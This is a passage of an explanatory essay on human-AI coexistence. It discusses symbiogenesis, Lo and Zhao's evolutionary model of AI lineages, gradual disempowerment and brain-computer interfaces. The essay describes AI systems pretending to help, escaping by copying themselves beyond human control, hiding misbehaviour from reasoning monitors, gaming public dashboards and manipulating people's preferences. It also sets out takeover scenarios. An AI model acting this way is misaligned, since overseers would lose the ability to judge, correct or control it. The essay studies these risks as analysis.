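Even shared genes don't always prevent conflict. In cancer, cells escape the body's controls and multiply at its expense. Rainey discusses tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that now spread from one animal to another and have evolved for many generations as separate lineages. He is interested in them because they began inside the animals they now harm, as AI began inside human society. He also expects that partnerships with self-copying AI systems would need policing, sanctions or the freedom to choose another partner. This blurs Softmax's contrast between organic and hierarchical alignment, since organic alignment seems to need a good deal of control to sustain it.

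Agarwal accepts much of this, listing cancers, evolutionary arms races, slavery and factory farming among the products of cooperative life. Agarwal also warns that groups of AI agents might learn to conceal their motives and settle into habits that are hard to change, but argues in defence that a world of many interacting agents may be coming whatever anyone does, so agents should learn to cooperate in it.

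The mitochondrion is a closer parallel to people and AI than the liver cell, and a less comforting one. Its ancestor joined with an unrelated partner, an archaeon, as people would with AI. It then lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus, which descends from the archaeon. Rainey warns that people could likewise end up in an "essential but subordinate role", and that having created AI would not protect them, because selection on a composite does not depend on which part came first. Mitochondria have prospered in number. But Softmax defines its goal as the flourishing of the group as a whole, and a group can flourish while its members lose their independence.

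### Audrey Tang and plex

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, returned from meeting Shear in Kyoto more hopeful about symbiogenesis. In a conversation with plex, a researcher who has worked on AI safety for about a decade, Tang distinguished it from symbiosis. Tang conceded that when partners live side by side, the one that maximises hardest will eventually take over. In symbiogenesis, Tang said, the larger agent makes the smaller one part of itself, and even a mitochondrion keeps some agency and is represented by the outer cell.

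In plex's view, a person alive today would find that outcome horrifying. More capable agents see further ahead and can steer towards situations that give them even more power to steer. If human input slows them down, those that reduce or drop it will outcompete those that keep it, and people will become "an unnecessary appendage". Tang offered the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks as a counterexample, because the superintelligent Minds that run its starships seem to enjoy having people aboard. But plex thinks the Culture works only because its Minds share values and would unite against one that did something repulsive. Without such enforcement, the Minds that devoted fewer resources to their passengers would gradually win. If every ship had to carry 100,000 conscious humans, the Minds would end up meeting the rule with as few resources as possible. Tang compared this to meeting a duty to keep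 a garden by filling it with plastic plants.

Small losses do compound in this way. Suppose two ships grow equally fast, except that one gives up 1 per cent of its resources each round to look after people. After 500 rounds it would have less than 1 per cent of what its rival has. But this assumes that the people contribute nothing. If they added more than the 1 per cent, the ship that kept them would outgrow its rival, so the outcome depends a lot on whether people stay useful to the systems they live with.

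Tang agreed that some means of punishing defectors is necessary. Both wanted a stable system at the top that prevents the worst outcomes and leaves people room to flourish beneath it, but they disagreed about how to achieve this.

Tang would start with communities of people and the limited AI systems they already use. The communities would first practise on today's recommendation algorithms, then use the improved systems to coordinate better, and only then create "Kamis", local stewards that each care for a single community. Tang thinks moral philosophy is hard when it has to cover everyone but fairly easy when it deals with particular people in a particular place, and calls this local approach "civic care". Communities would settle what they could among themselves and pass the rest up one level at a time.

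This draws on Coherent Blended Volition, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in 2012 in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI system should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, and act on that. Goertzel's version relies on people's own ability to blend their wishes over time. Tang stressed that blending differs from averaging. If half a village wants a market in the square on Sundays and half wants quiet, averaging their wishes gives a small Sunday market that satisfies neither side. If they talk, they might agree on Saturdays, which neither side had suggested. An AI system would coach or facilitate such talks, with a duty to the relationship between the people rather than to any one person's preferences.

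The local stewards worried plex most, because a fairly powerful system that can partly shape itself will tend to become a very powerful one, so its limits won't hold, and companies will make more money from systems without limits. Tang pointed out that the world gave up Freon, the refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, and that governments set the deadline before the replacements were commercially viable. But plex thought nobody had ever held back a technology as valuable as AI, and that it would be much easier to hide a breach of the rules than to detect one. Decisions that looked good to each community could also add up to a "cancer in the system" that none of them noticed.

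Tang suggested public dashboards of measures such as polarisation, so that people could see when AI systems were moving away from what they wanted. According to plex, this would help only until the systems became clever enough to keep the numbers looking good as things got worse.

Tang agreed with plex that a powerful AI system with any preferences of its own could manipulate people by showing them things that led them to ask for what it already wanted. Tang added that recommendation systems arguably do this now, and that people who can't align those shouldn't move on to anything stronger. Both also thought it would help if the public worked out what kind of future it wants, and if alignment researchers could understand each other's terms. Tang hoped that Softmax's simulated worlds could test some of the arguments, but plex doubted that toy agents would behave like a system that knows it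 can defeat humans.

Late in the conversation, Tang said that a well-coordinated public would stop if the next step up in AI could not be taken safely, and plex called this a "win condition". Afterwards, plex still expected that powerful AI would need a theory of alignment that holds at any level of capability, but ranked Tang's work among the most useful approaches available.

When plex asked what would stop people from losing influence in a world that also contained strongly superhuman systems, Tang answered that communities of people are already the superintelligence we are looking for. This is a good reason to help people make decisions together, including the decision not to build such systems, but it doesn't explain how people could safely become part of one.

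## Whether mutual dependence keeps AI systems useful to people

Softmax expects the members of a group to cooperate because they need each other, and plex's argument about competition depended on whether people stay useful to the AI systems around them. In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people, much as people depend on the lower animals. The comparison is not very reassuring, because people keep some of the animals they depend on in battery farms.

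In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) turned Butler's idea into a mathematical model. They found that dependence on people makes AI systems helpful only if people can also tell the helpful systems from the rest and give those systems more of something they need.

### Helping as insurance

Lo and Zhao treat AI systems as a population that evolves. Their basic unit, an instance, is enough computing power to run one copy of a standard model. A lineage is a set of instances that share a policy, such as one company's family of models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year. An instance's "offspring" are the instances that its earnings pay for in the next cycle. In the model, policies that bring in more computing power become more common, whether or not any AI system wants offspring.

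In each cycle, an instance either spends everything it earns on making more instances or spends part of it on a service to people, such as public health work. Lo and Zhao call the second choice "aligned", so alignment here means behaviour that benefits people, whatever the system's aims.

Helping people slightly slows a lineage's growth in normal cycles, because it leaves fewer resources for making new instances. It may make people richer and better able to support AI systems, but rival lineages that did nothing to help get the same benefit. However, the instances of a lineage share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and hardware, so a single shock can hit all of them at once. People then choose which instances to restore, and if they favour those that helped them, a lineage that helped is more likely to recover.

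The model uses these symbols:

- *f* is the share of a lineage's instances that help people.
- *p* is the chance that a cycle brings a shock.
- *c* is the cost of helping, as a fraction of what an instance earns.
- *s* is targeting accuracy, the chance that people restore an instance that helped. They restore one that didn't help with chance 1 − *s*. Accuracy runs from ½, when people restore instances indiscriminately, to 1.
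- *r* = 2*s* − 1 is the difference between those two chances.
- h_H is human restoration capacity, the number of instances that people's help adds for each instance they restore.
- h_A is the number of instances that each instance carries through a shock without people's help.
- *m* is the number of offspring an instance has in a normal cycle if it doesn't help.

A lineage multiplies by m(1 − fc) in a normal cycle and by (1 − s)h_H + h_A + f·r·h_H in a shock. Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

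p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f·r·h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

Helping a little more raises growth after shocks and lowers it in normal cycles. At the best value of *f*, these two effects balance:

p·r·h_H / [(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f·r·h_H] = (1 − p)c / (1 − fc)

Solving for *f* gives the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours when people provide only restoration:

**f∗ = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r**

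Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. If people restore instances indiscriminately, *r* and the favoured share are both 0. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The term with 1 − *s* subtracts the restoration that people mistakenly give to instances that didn't help, and the term with h_A/h_H subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

### A worked example

Suppose that a shock occurs in one cycle in fifty (*p* = 0.02) and that an instance gives up a twentieth of its earnings by helping (*c* = 0.05). If people target perfectly and lineages cannot restore themselves, the favoured share is 0.02/0.05, or 0.40.

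A lineage that helps some of the time can end up larger than one that always helps. Over 100 cycles with two shocks, for example, a lineage that never helps disappears in the first shock because nobody restores it. One that always helps survives both shocks intact, but it grows 5 per cent less in each of the other 98 cycles and ends up at about 0.7 per cent of the size it would have reached if helping did not slow its growth. A lineage that helps 40 per cent of the time grows only 2 per cent less in normal cycles. People restore only two-fifths of it after each shock, yet it ends up at about 2.2 per cent of that same size, more than three times as large as the lineage that always helps.

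If people make mistakes, restoring nine in ten of the instances that helped and one in ten of those that didn't, then *s* = 0.9, *r* = 0.8 and the favoured share falls to 0.40 − 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.28. If lineages can also restore themselves at a fifth of human capacity, the share falls by another 0.245, to about 0.03. It reaches zero when their capacity is about 0.23 of people's, and at that point a lineage would stop helping.

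Mistakes alone can also reduce the favoured share to zero. In this example, that happens once accuracy falls to about 78 per cent, even if lineages cannot restore themselves at all. The company behind Ruth's assistant depends on her subscription, but she rarely checks the assistant's work and always gives it the highest rating. She would support a worse assistant just as readily, so her accuracy is probably close to 50 per cent, and the company's dependence on her does little to keep the assistant helpful.

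Regular rewards work much better than rescue. Suppose people judged which instances were helpful with the same 90 per cent accuracy, and gave those instances extra resources worth 6.25 per cent of normal earnings. The reward would cover the cost of helping, since 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.05, and the favoured share would be 1 regardless of how rare shocks were or how well lineages could restore themselves. Customers already do something similar when they pay for services they like, so ordinary markets may matter more than rescue, as long as people have enough money for their spending to matter.

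The insurance also relies on the instances of a lineage acting independently, so that some have been helping when a shock arrives. Copies with the same weights may well act alike. In the extreme case, where the whole lineage makes the same choice in each cycle, Lo and Zhao find that selection favours either always helping or never helping. With the numbers above, it favours never helping at 90 per cent accuracy. Accuracy would have to reach about 92.5 per cent for selection to favour helping.

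### When the incentive disappears

An AI lineage can gain protection by helping people, who can restore it after a shock, or by developing its own repair systems. In the model, selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources. As soon as self-repair gives more, the share of resources that selection favours putting into helping people drops to zero. Population growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed amount after each shock, every new instance leaves less for the others, so helping people brings less protection in return.

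People may also stop choosing AI systems by how helpful they are. Finding out which systems are helpful takes time and money, and the benefits reach everyone, including people who did none of the work. Lo and Zhao therefore describe this targeting as a public good. In their model, if everyone shares the benefits equally, people who target have fewer descendants than those who don't, and targeting dies out. If those who target keep some of the benefit for themselves, targeting can survive, but only if enough people already do it. In the worked example, with no self-restoration, about 69 per cent of people would have to target at 90 per cent accuracy before selection favoured any alignment.

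Taxpayers often solve problems like this by paying for inspectors, as they do with food and aircraft. Lo and Zhao's model has only two inherited types of human, and they acknowledge that institutions could change the outcome. Their result is a good argument against leaving inspection to individual customers, but it doesn't show that inspection won't happen.

Even where selection favours some alignment, it may be too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity adds to human population growth and self-directed activity reduces it, with both effects increasing as AI systems outnumber people. If β₊ is the benefit and β₋ the harm, and there is no ceiling on AI's influence, the aligned share has to exceed:

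β₋ / (β₊ + β₋)

If the harm is half as large as the benefit, people need a share above one-third. The 0.40 in the example would be enough, but the 0.28 would not. If harm and benefit are equal, even 0.40 is too low.

In the model, if AI systems can outgrow people without human help and the share of aligned systems stays too low, the human population falls towards zero. If AI systems cannot restore themselves at all, they can't wipe people out, because a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, the next shocks reduce their numbers, and people recover. This is the best-supported part of Butler's hope, but it means only that people will not die out, and they could survive in very poor conditions.

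With some self-restoration, luck can decide the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, the aligned share passed the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of cases. Lo and Zhao show a good run with five shocks in the first human generation and a bad run with only one. In the good run, frequent failures held AI systems back while the human population grew large enough for its help to be worth earning.

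### Punishing systems that don't help

At present, people can refuse to deploy or fund an AI system they dislike without waiting for a shock. Lo and Zhao model this refusal as a penalty that removes part of the system's growth. Besides helping or not helping, a lineage in this model can pretend to help, or escape by copying itself somewhere people don't control. In their example, helping reduces growth by 10 per cent, pretending by 15 and escaping by 20, and inspectors misjudge one honest instance in ten. The table gives growth relative to a lineage with no such reductions or penalties, with the winner in bold.

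| Penalty | Doesn't help | Helps | Pretends to help | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

A weak penalty isn't worth avoiding. A very strong one hurts the honest lineage whenever inspectors misjudge it, while the pretender is never penalised. Real helpfulness wins only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Lo and Zhao cite a similar result from training, where researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. The model suggests that better inspection helps more than harsher punishment, because a wider range of penalties works when inspectors make fewer mistakes.

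Alignment that people have achieved through control can also fade when the control ends. If people then help every AI system equally, helping lowers a system's reproduction by 5 per cent per AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations in a human one, the ratio of always-helpful to unhelpful instances would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value within a human generation (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). The decline is slower if people go on favouring systems that help. In three simulations of this slower decline, the aligned share still averaged at least 0.87 over the first human generation after control ended, although it was heading for between 0.20 and 0.48, so people who saw only the first few decades might reasonably think the problem was solved.

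Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They have no record of the kind of failure the model needs, so nobody knows what *p* is. The result also evidently depends on the values assumed. When they drew 400,000 random combinations of plausible-looking values, with no self-restoration, only 2.4 per cent gave people enough alignment. When they made four of the ranges more favourable at once, 99.7 per cent did. The model leaves out companies deciding what to train, and AI systems that foresee the pressure on them and plan around it. Selection can also be very slow. In the simulations just described, the population took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to its final state, and it seems very unlikely that anyone will still be building AI systems in today's way by then.

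The model's main point doesn't depend on these numbers, though. Anyone who hopes that dependence will keep AI systems helpful has to explain what people will withhold from unhelpful systems and how people will identify them.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are mainly concerned that economies, governments and cultures could stop serving people even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

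Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy, but that institutions also serve people because they need human work and thought to function. They think most people underestimate the effect of this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Their economic example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because customers will pay, and customers can pay mostly because they do useful work too. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and so does the spending that gives companies a reason to make coffee. Businesses that keep people in charge lose to those that don't, much as the generous starships lose to the mean ones in plex's example.

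Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that relies on income tax has reason to educate its citizens and listen to them. Governments funded by oil can be less responsive, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded by taxes from AI companies. Autonomous weapons might fire on a crowd when soldiers would refuse, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

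Culture has depended on people as well. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities, which put a rough limit on how harmful beliefs could become. AI systems that write, spread and respond to ideas would weaken that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend entirely on a government that no longer depended on them. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, restricting AI systems' ownership of property, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. But they regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because the more companies and countries lose by obeying a limit, the more reason they have to evade it. They think people's loss of influence could become permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

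Their history may slightly overstate how well dependence protects people. Plantation owners relied completely on the labour of slaves and treated them atrociously. Being needed for their work has protected people mainly where they could withhold it, by striking, leaving or rebelling, which is close to what Lo and Zhao found about targeting. The worry about AI is, more precisely, that people would lose this protection, since withholding work is useless if employers don't need it.

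### Arguments against gradual disempowerment

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), called the paper by Kulveit and colleagues one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control. He also saw no reason to expect AI systems to collude against people, especially Chinese systems with American ones, and thought lasting checks and balances were far more likely. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on collusion, because they attribute the harm to competition. Cowen's question about control is harder to answer. If people never steered the economy as a whole, they can't lose that ability, but they can lose the wages and usefulness that made the economy work for them without it.

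Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. Society in these scenarios slides towards catastrophe without a serious fight, whereas people in the past have organised, resisted and changed how they used new technologies. The complaint about the lack of conflict is fair, but Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why resistance might fail, including surveillance and the money that AI companies could spend on politics. The two sides therefore disagree about whether people would resist early enough.

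*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, relies on politics, since people "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". Kulveit and colleagues accept that people may keep the vote, but doubt that it will matter much if AI systems draft the laws, advise the politicians and run the government departments.

The most detailed reply is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment story either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. When wages disappear, the income from AI goes to its owners, who are human. They could have AI systems invest for them, and could tax any AI systems that earned their own money. He also finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them, since there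 are few enough of them to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment has been solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit answered that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that official power can become a formality. British officials, for example, still collect taxes in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government uses them. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, not the people nominally in charge. David Duvenaud, a coauthor of the paper, similarly told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the English aristocracy owned the land and had all the connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth.

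A reader of Davidson's post pointed out that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave up power partly because of those executions. On this reading, the history of monarchy is a better guide to a violent AI takeover than to a gradual one. The aristocrats are a better example for Kulveit and Duvenaud, but they also fit Davidson's argument, because the power they lost went to other people. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, used them to question whether gradual, peaceful disempowerment would be bad, given that few people now regret the aristocracy's decline. But most people's descendants gained from that decline, and it is far from obvious who would gain from the gradual disempowerment of humans.

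Davidson also thinks there is time, because a gradual problem becomes visible as it develops and people will have much better AI systems to help them deal with it. Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* lists this reasoning among the ways alignment researchers avoid the argument. Waiting is reasonable if people keep the power to act on what they learn, but whether they will keep it is in dispute. Lo and Zhao want people to set up good evaluation and targeted rewards while they can still shape how AI develops.

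One of Davidson's suggestions could be adopted now. A government could give everyone a sum of money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that the state didn't have to approve every year, which partly answers the point about shifting the burden. But they would still depend on the state not to take their investments. A government that takes too much of people's wages has a reason to stop, because people work less. It wouldn't have that reason if it took their shares in AI companies, because the AI systems would keep working as before.

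## Joining a person's mind to an AI system

AI systems and the institutions around them may stop needing people. One response is to make people part of the AI systems. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk have argued for this, and each has helped found a company that develops brain-computer interfaces, which are devices that read from the brain, write to it, or both.

### Rival species and slow talkers

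Altman, in *The Merge* (2017), argued roughly as follows:

1. Unless people destroy themselves first, someone will build AI that is smarter than people.
2. People and that AI would be like two species that both want to be dominant, when only one can be.
3. Two species in that position will come into conflict.
4. A merger would replace the two sides with one team, whose members all care about each other's well-being.
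5. A merger is therefore probably the best outcome people can hope for.

Altman supports the first premise with a general rule that science eventually achieves whatever physics allows. AI has advanced so much since 2017 that the premise now needs little defence. But "eventually" still lets people choose when and how. Altman ends by asking for worldwide coordination, which would be pointless if nobody could affect the outcome.

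It is less certain that people and AI systems will be rivals. People want status and territory because of how they evolved, but a chess engine can beat everyone alive without wanting to be champion. An AI system might still compete with people for electricity and computing power, since almost any ambitious goal requires them. Whether it does depends on its aims, which alignment researchers are trying to get right. If they succeed, there will be no rivalry for a merger to remove. Otherwise, a merger would join a person to a system whose aims require things the person wants to keep, and the conflict might continue within the merged mind.

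Altman thought the merger had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He admitted he had become addicted to the internet himself. This is a discouraging example of co-adaptation, since few people would describe themselves and their feed as a team whose members care about each other. Altman also counted becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as a possible form of merger. By that definition, Ruth merged with her assistant years ago, even though it still belongs to a company with its own aims.

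Musk has also told people to merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, as Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him. But his argument is mostly about the speed of communication. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, he estimated that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.) An AI system might manage trillions of bits per second. Musk said that even a benign AI would get bored, because talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree". He wants Neuralink to make human communication faster, and thought it might carry a million bits per second within five years. muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis* quotes him as saying that a much higher output rate could "better align collective human will with AI".

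By Musk's own figures, this wouldn't help much. An AI system that communicates at a terabit per second is a trillion times faster than a person who communicates at one bit per second. If an implant raised the person's rate to a megabit per second, the AI would still be a million times faster. The brain may not be able to use that much bandwidth anyway. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), estimated that people think and act at only about ten bits per second, even when typing fast or playing video games.

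Musk also called people a possible "source of will" for AI, and compared this to the brain. In his account, the limbic system, which produces basic drives, is much less intelligent than the cortex, yet the cortex works to satisfy it. He described computers and phones as a third layer that serves both, and gave Tinder as an example. If he is right, the part that supplies the will doesn't need to keep up with the part that thinks, so speed may matter less than he believes.

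The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), thinks the comparison with the limbic system and the cortex fails because an unaligned AI system would be a more intelligent optimiser than the person it joined, with goals of its own. The limbic system doesn't have that relation to the cortex.

### What the implants do now

An accident at a lake in 2016 paralysed Noland Arbaugh from the neck down. For years he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. Vance's *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine profile with the same title as Altman's essay, describes how Arbaugh became Neuralink's first patient in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the brain area that controls movement. When he thinks about where the cursor should go, software turns the signals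 into movement on the screen. Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that only about 10 to 15 per cent of Arbaugh's electrodes were working. Even so, Arbaugh says on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page that he found work through the implant.

In late November 2026, Neuralink announced that American regulators had approved its first "pivotal" trial, and by then more than 30 people had taken part in its trials (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Pivotal trials are late-stage trials that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement, may be eligible. One earlier participant with ALS, Bradford Smith, already types using only brain signals. The implant remains experimental and does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s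 Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Neuralink is also running a trial that decodes words from thought, and plans another to restore some sight to people with severe vision loss.

These are impressive medical results, but they are weak evidence that people can merge with AI. Arbaugh's implant works like a very good computer mouse, transmitting his intended movements without sending any thoughts into his brain, though Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain". Musk himself separates the two projects. He wants to treat damaged nerves first, because only a large benefit can justify the risks of a new device, and to consider healthy people once thousands of patients have used it safely for years. But he also asks, "While we're in there, why not?", and hopes to give paralysed patients a faster connection than anyone else has.

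Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, began with the long-term aim of joining people's minds to AI. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reported its first funding round in January, with OpenAI among the investors. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, the company wants to reach far more of the brain than electrodes can, without inserting anything into the tissue. It plans to use ultrasound, which would penetrate many centimetres into the brain, and specially designed proteins inside the neurons, which would make their activity easier for the ultrasound to detect.

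Most of this technology doesn't exist yet in a form doctors could use. Merge Labs hasn't explained how it would get the proteins into the neurons. Doing so would presumably require gene therapy, but no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years. In September 2026 the company licensed ultrasound chips from Butterfly Network (2026), whose announcement describes research and development but no product.

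Ultrasound is also slow, because it usually tracks changes in blood volume, which follow the activity of neurons. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, puts its spatial resolution at about a tenth of a millimetre and its effective time resolution at one to two seconds. With a two-second delay, a machine would learn what someone wants no faster than by listening to them speak. The proteins may overcome this, but that work is still at the research stage. Zhang adds that systems that use ultrasound to both read and change brain activity remain at the proof-of-concept stage.

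OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that such interfaces will need AI that can "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals". This is a reasonable approach, similar to how phone keyboards correct typing mistakes. But the noisier the signal, the more the AI has to guess, and the person may not be able to tell which parts it guessed. Such an interface would put more AI between Ruth and her brother's messages, even though it would feel more direct.

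### Enhancing people, merging them or reading their values

In *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021), the philosopher Robert Long distinguished three things that brain-computer interfaces might do: enhance human intelligence, merge people with AI, and supply better information about what people think and value. Founders tend to conflate these, though the three require quite different technology and face quite different objections.

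niplav imagines enhancement letting people look up a fact in mid-conversation, hold eleven items in mind instead of seven, or send a colleague a complicated idea without having to explain it. Alignment researchers with these abilities might solve problems they can't solve now. In the most ambitious version, people would become so intelligent that nobody would need to build superintelligent machines.

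But researchers who make AI more powerful would want the implants too. If an implant doubled everyone's speed, the people building dangerous systems would also move twice as fast, and alignment researchers would be no further ahead. niplav therefore thinks enhancement helps only if it makes people wiser as well as cleverer, or if a safety-minded company keeps the best implants for safety-minded researchers. With the second approach, a small group of enhanced people might become "drunk with power".

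Merging is harder to assess because hardly anyone explains what it means. niplav suggests that a person might use an implant to rate the outcomes an AI system proposes. Or the person might take over the part of the AI's thinking most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, or have the power to override its decisions directly. Someone at a keyboard could already do all of this, only more slowly, so niplav concludes that merging is "just faster interaction". If an implant makes people twice as good at supervising an AI system, the advantage disappears when the system becomes twice as capable.

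Like plex, niplav thinks that AI systems working alone could outcompete a person joined to an AI once the person becomes the bottleneck. An unaligned AI would have a further reason to get rid of its human partner, because the partner could change its decisions and so stop it from achieving its goals. Beneath niplav's essay, a reader quoted the researcher Carl Shulman's remark that using an interface to create aligned AI basically requires an aligned AI to link with.

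niplav found it worrying that Musk had built a company on a vision with no clearly articulated path to success. Five years later, Blania told Core Memory that an interface would help people use very capable AI to become more imaginative and creative. That is an argument for enhancement. It doesn't explain how the person would keep control.

Long was most interested in supplying information, which requires only reading from the brain. A person who types answers for half an hour produces a few pages of text. With a sensor on their head, they would also produce a record of how they reacted to each question. Long describes several ways to use this:

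- Developers could train a model to imitate people's brain activity along with their words, in the hope that it would think about the words in a more human way.
- When people judge an AI system's answers, their brain activity could add shades of approval that a simple yes or no leaves out.
- Researchers trying to infer what someone values could use the brain data to rule out some of the explanations that fit the person's behaviour.

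The hope has survived. A recent podcast, *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*, features Thorsten Zander, who develops devices that read a person's mental state from outside the skull. But someone would first have to establish which signals mean approval, and Long wasn't sure that brain data would work better than asking people to rate answers from 1 to 10. niplav doubts that the brain keeps its deepest values separate from its plans and habits. If it doesn't, those values would be hard to find. A commenter on *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* thinks the whole approach misses the difficulty, which is aiming an AI system at anything at all rather than helping it understand what people want.

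Like every measure based on approval, brain data would also fail to show whether the AI system had shaped what the person approves of. A scan of Ruth reading one of her assistant's letters would show that her pleasure was real, but not that the assistant had taught her to like letters of that kind. Brain data might still catch some things that ratings miss, such as when a person says they agree because they are tired of arguing.

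### Write access and timing

Anything that can write to the brain could also be used to manipulate it. niplav argues that an unaligned AI with this access might take over a person and use them to make copies of itself or to reach factories and computers. People have had a long time to develop defences against manipulation through speech, but not against signals sent directly to their neurons. Engineers could limit the connection to a few bits and a small region of the brain, but this would make it much less useful.

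This objection doesn't apply to an interface that only reads from the brain, although niplav notes that a clever system could still manipulate someone through whatever they look at, including the tools they use to inspect it. The objection is also weaker for some devices that write to the brain than for others. Neuralink's planned implant for blind people would stimulate the visual cortex, and its worst likely failure is a bad picture. The danger grows with how much of a person's experience a device can affect, and Merge Labs wants to affect as much as possible. Its co-founder Sumner Norman told Core Memory that an interface has to interact with the whole of a person's experience, "both input and output".

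In a 2017 article on Neuralink that niplav discusses, Tim Urban described how Musk expects a merger to feel. If the AI solved a problem, the person would think "I got it", and if the two disagreed, the person would feel in two minds. This sounds pleasant for the user, but they would no longer notice that an idea came from somewhere else, which is the cue people rely on when they decide whether to check it.

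Timing is another problem. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports that participants worried the hardware might arrive after AI that matches people at most tasks. Musk's own forecasts add to this worry. The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) reports his July prediction that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans will no longer be in control in ten. By then Neuralink may have a good product for people with paralysis, but it is unlikely to have a billion healthy customers.

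AI could speed up the neuroscience, as OpenAI expects, but it can't do much to shorten the years of testing needed to find out whether an implant is safe over the long term. Even an interface that arrived in time might not stay useful for long. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and best-known advocate of merging, once thought that connecting brains directly to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades. The timing objection is weakest against Long's proposal for supplying information, because parts of it might work with existing sensors.

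### Otto's notebook and Ruth's assistant

Joining a person's mind to an AI system may not require surgery, if Clark and Chalmers are right that the mind can extend beyond the skull. Their best-known example, retold in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, involves two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has a poor memory because of dementia, so he looks up the address in a notebook where he writes down everything he learns. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. Their "parity principle", which *Extended active inference* quotes, is that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should call it thinking when it happens elsewhere.

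Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that coupling is not constitution, because a thing can affect a process, and depend on it in turn, without being part of it. An air conditioner's compressor keeps liquid moving so that it evaporates, but the evaporation happens only in one coil. In the same way, Otto's notebook might affect his thinking constantly while all the thinking went on in his head. Clark answers that the question is whether the notebook is part of a system that thinks, not whether it thinks by itself, since a single neuron doesn't think either.

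This is a fair answer, but it needs a rule for what counts as part of a mind. Without one, the phone book would be part of everyone's. *Enacting Media* gives the usual conditions as reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility. Clark and Chalmers's original paper had a fourth, about how the information came to be stored. The table applies all four to Otto's notebook and to Ruth's assistant on the morning after its maker replaced the underlying model.

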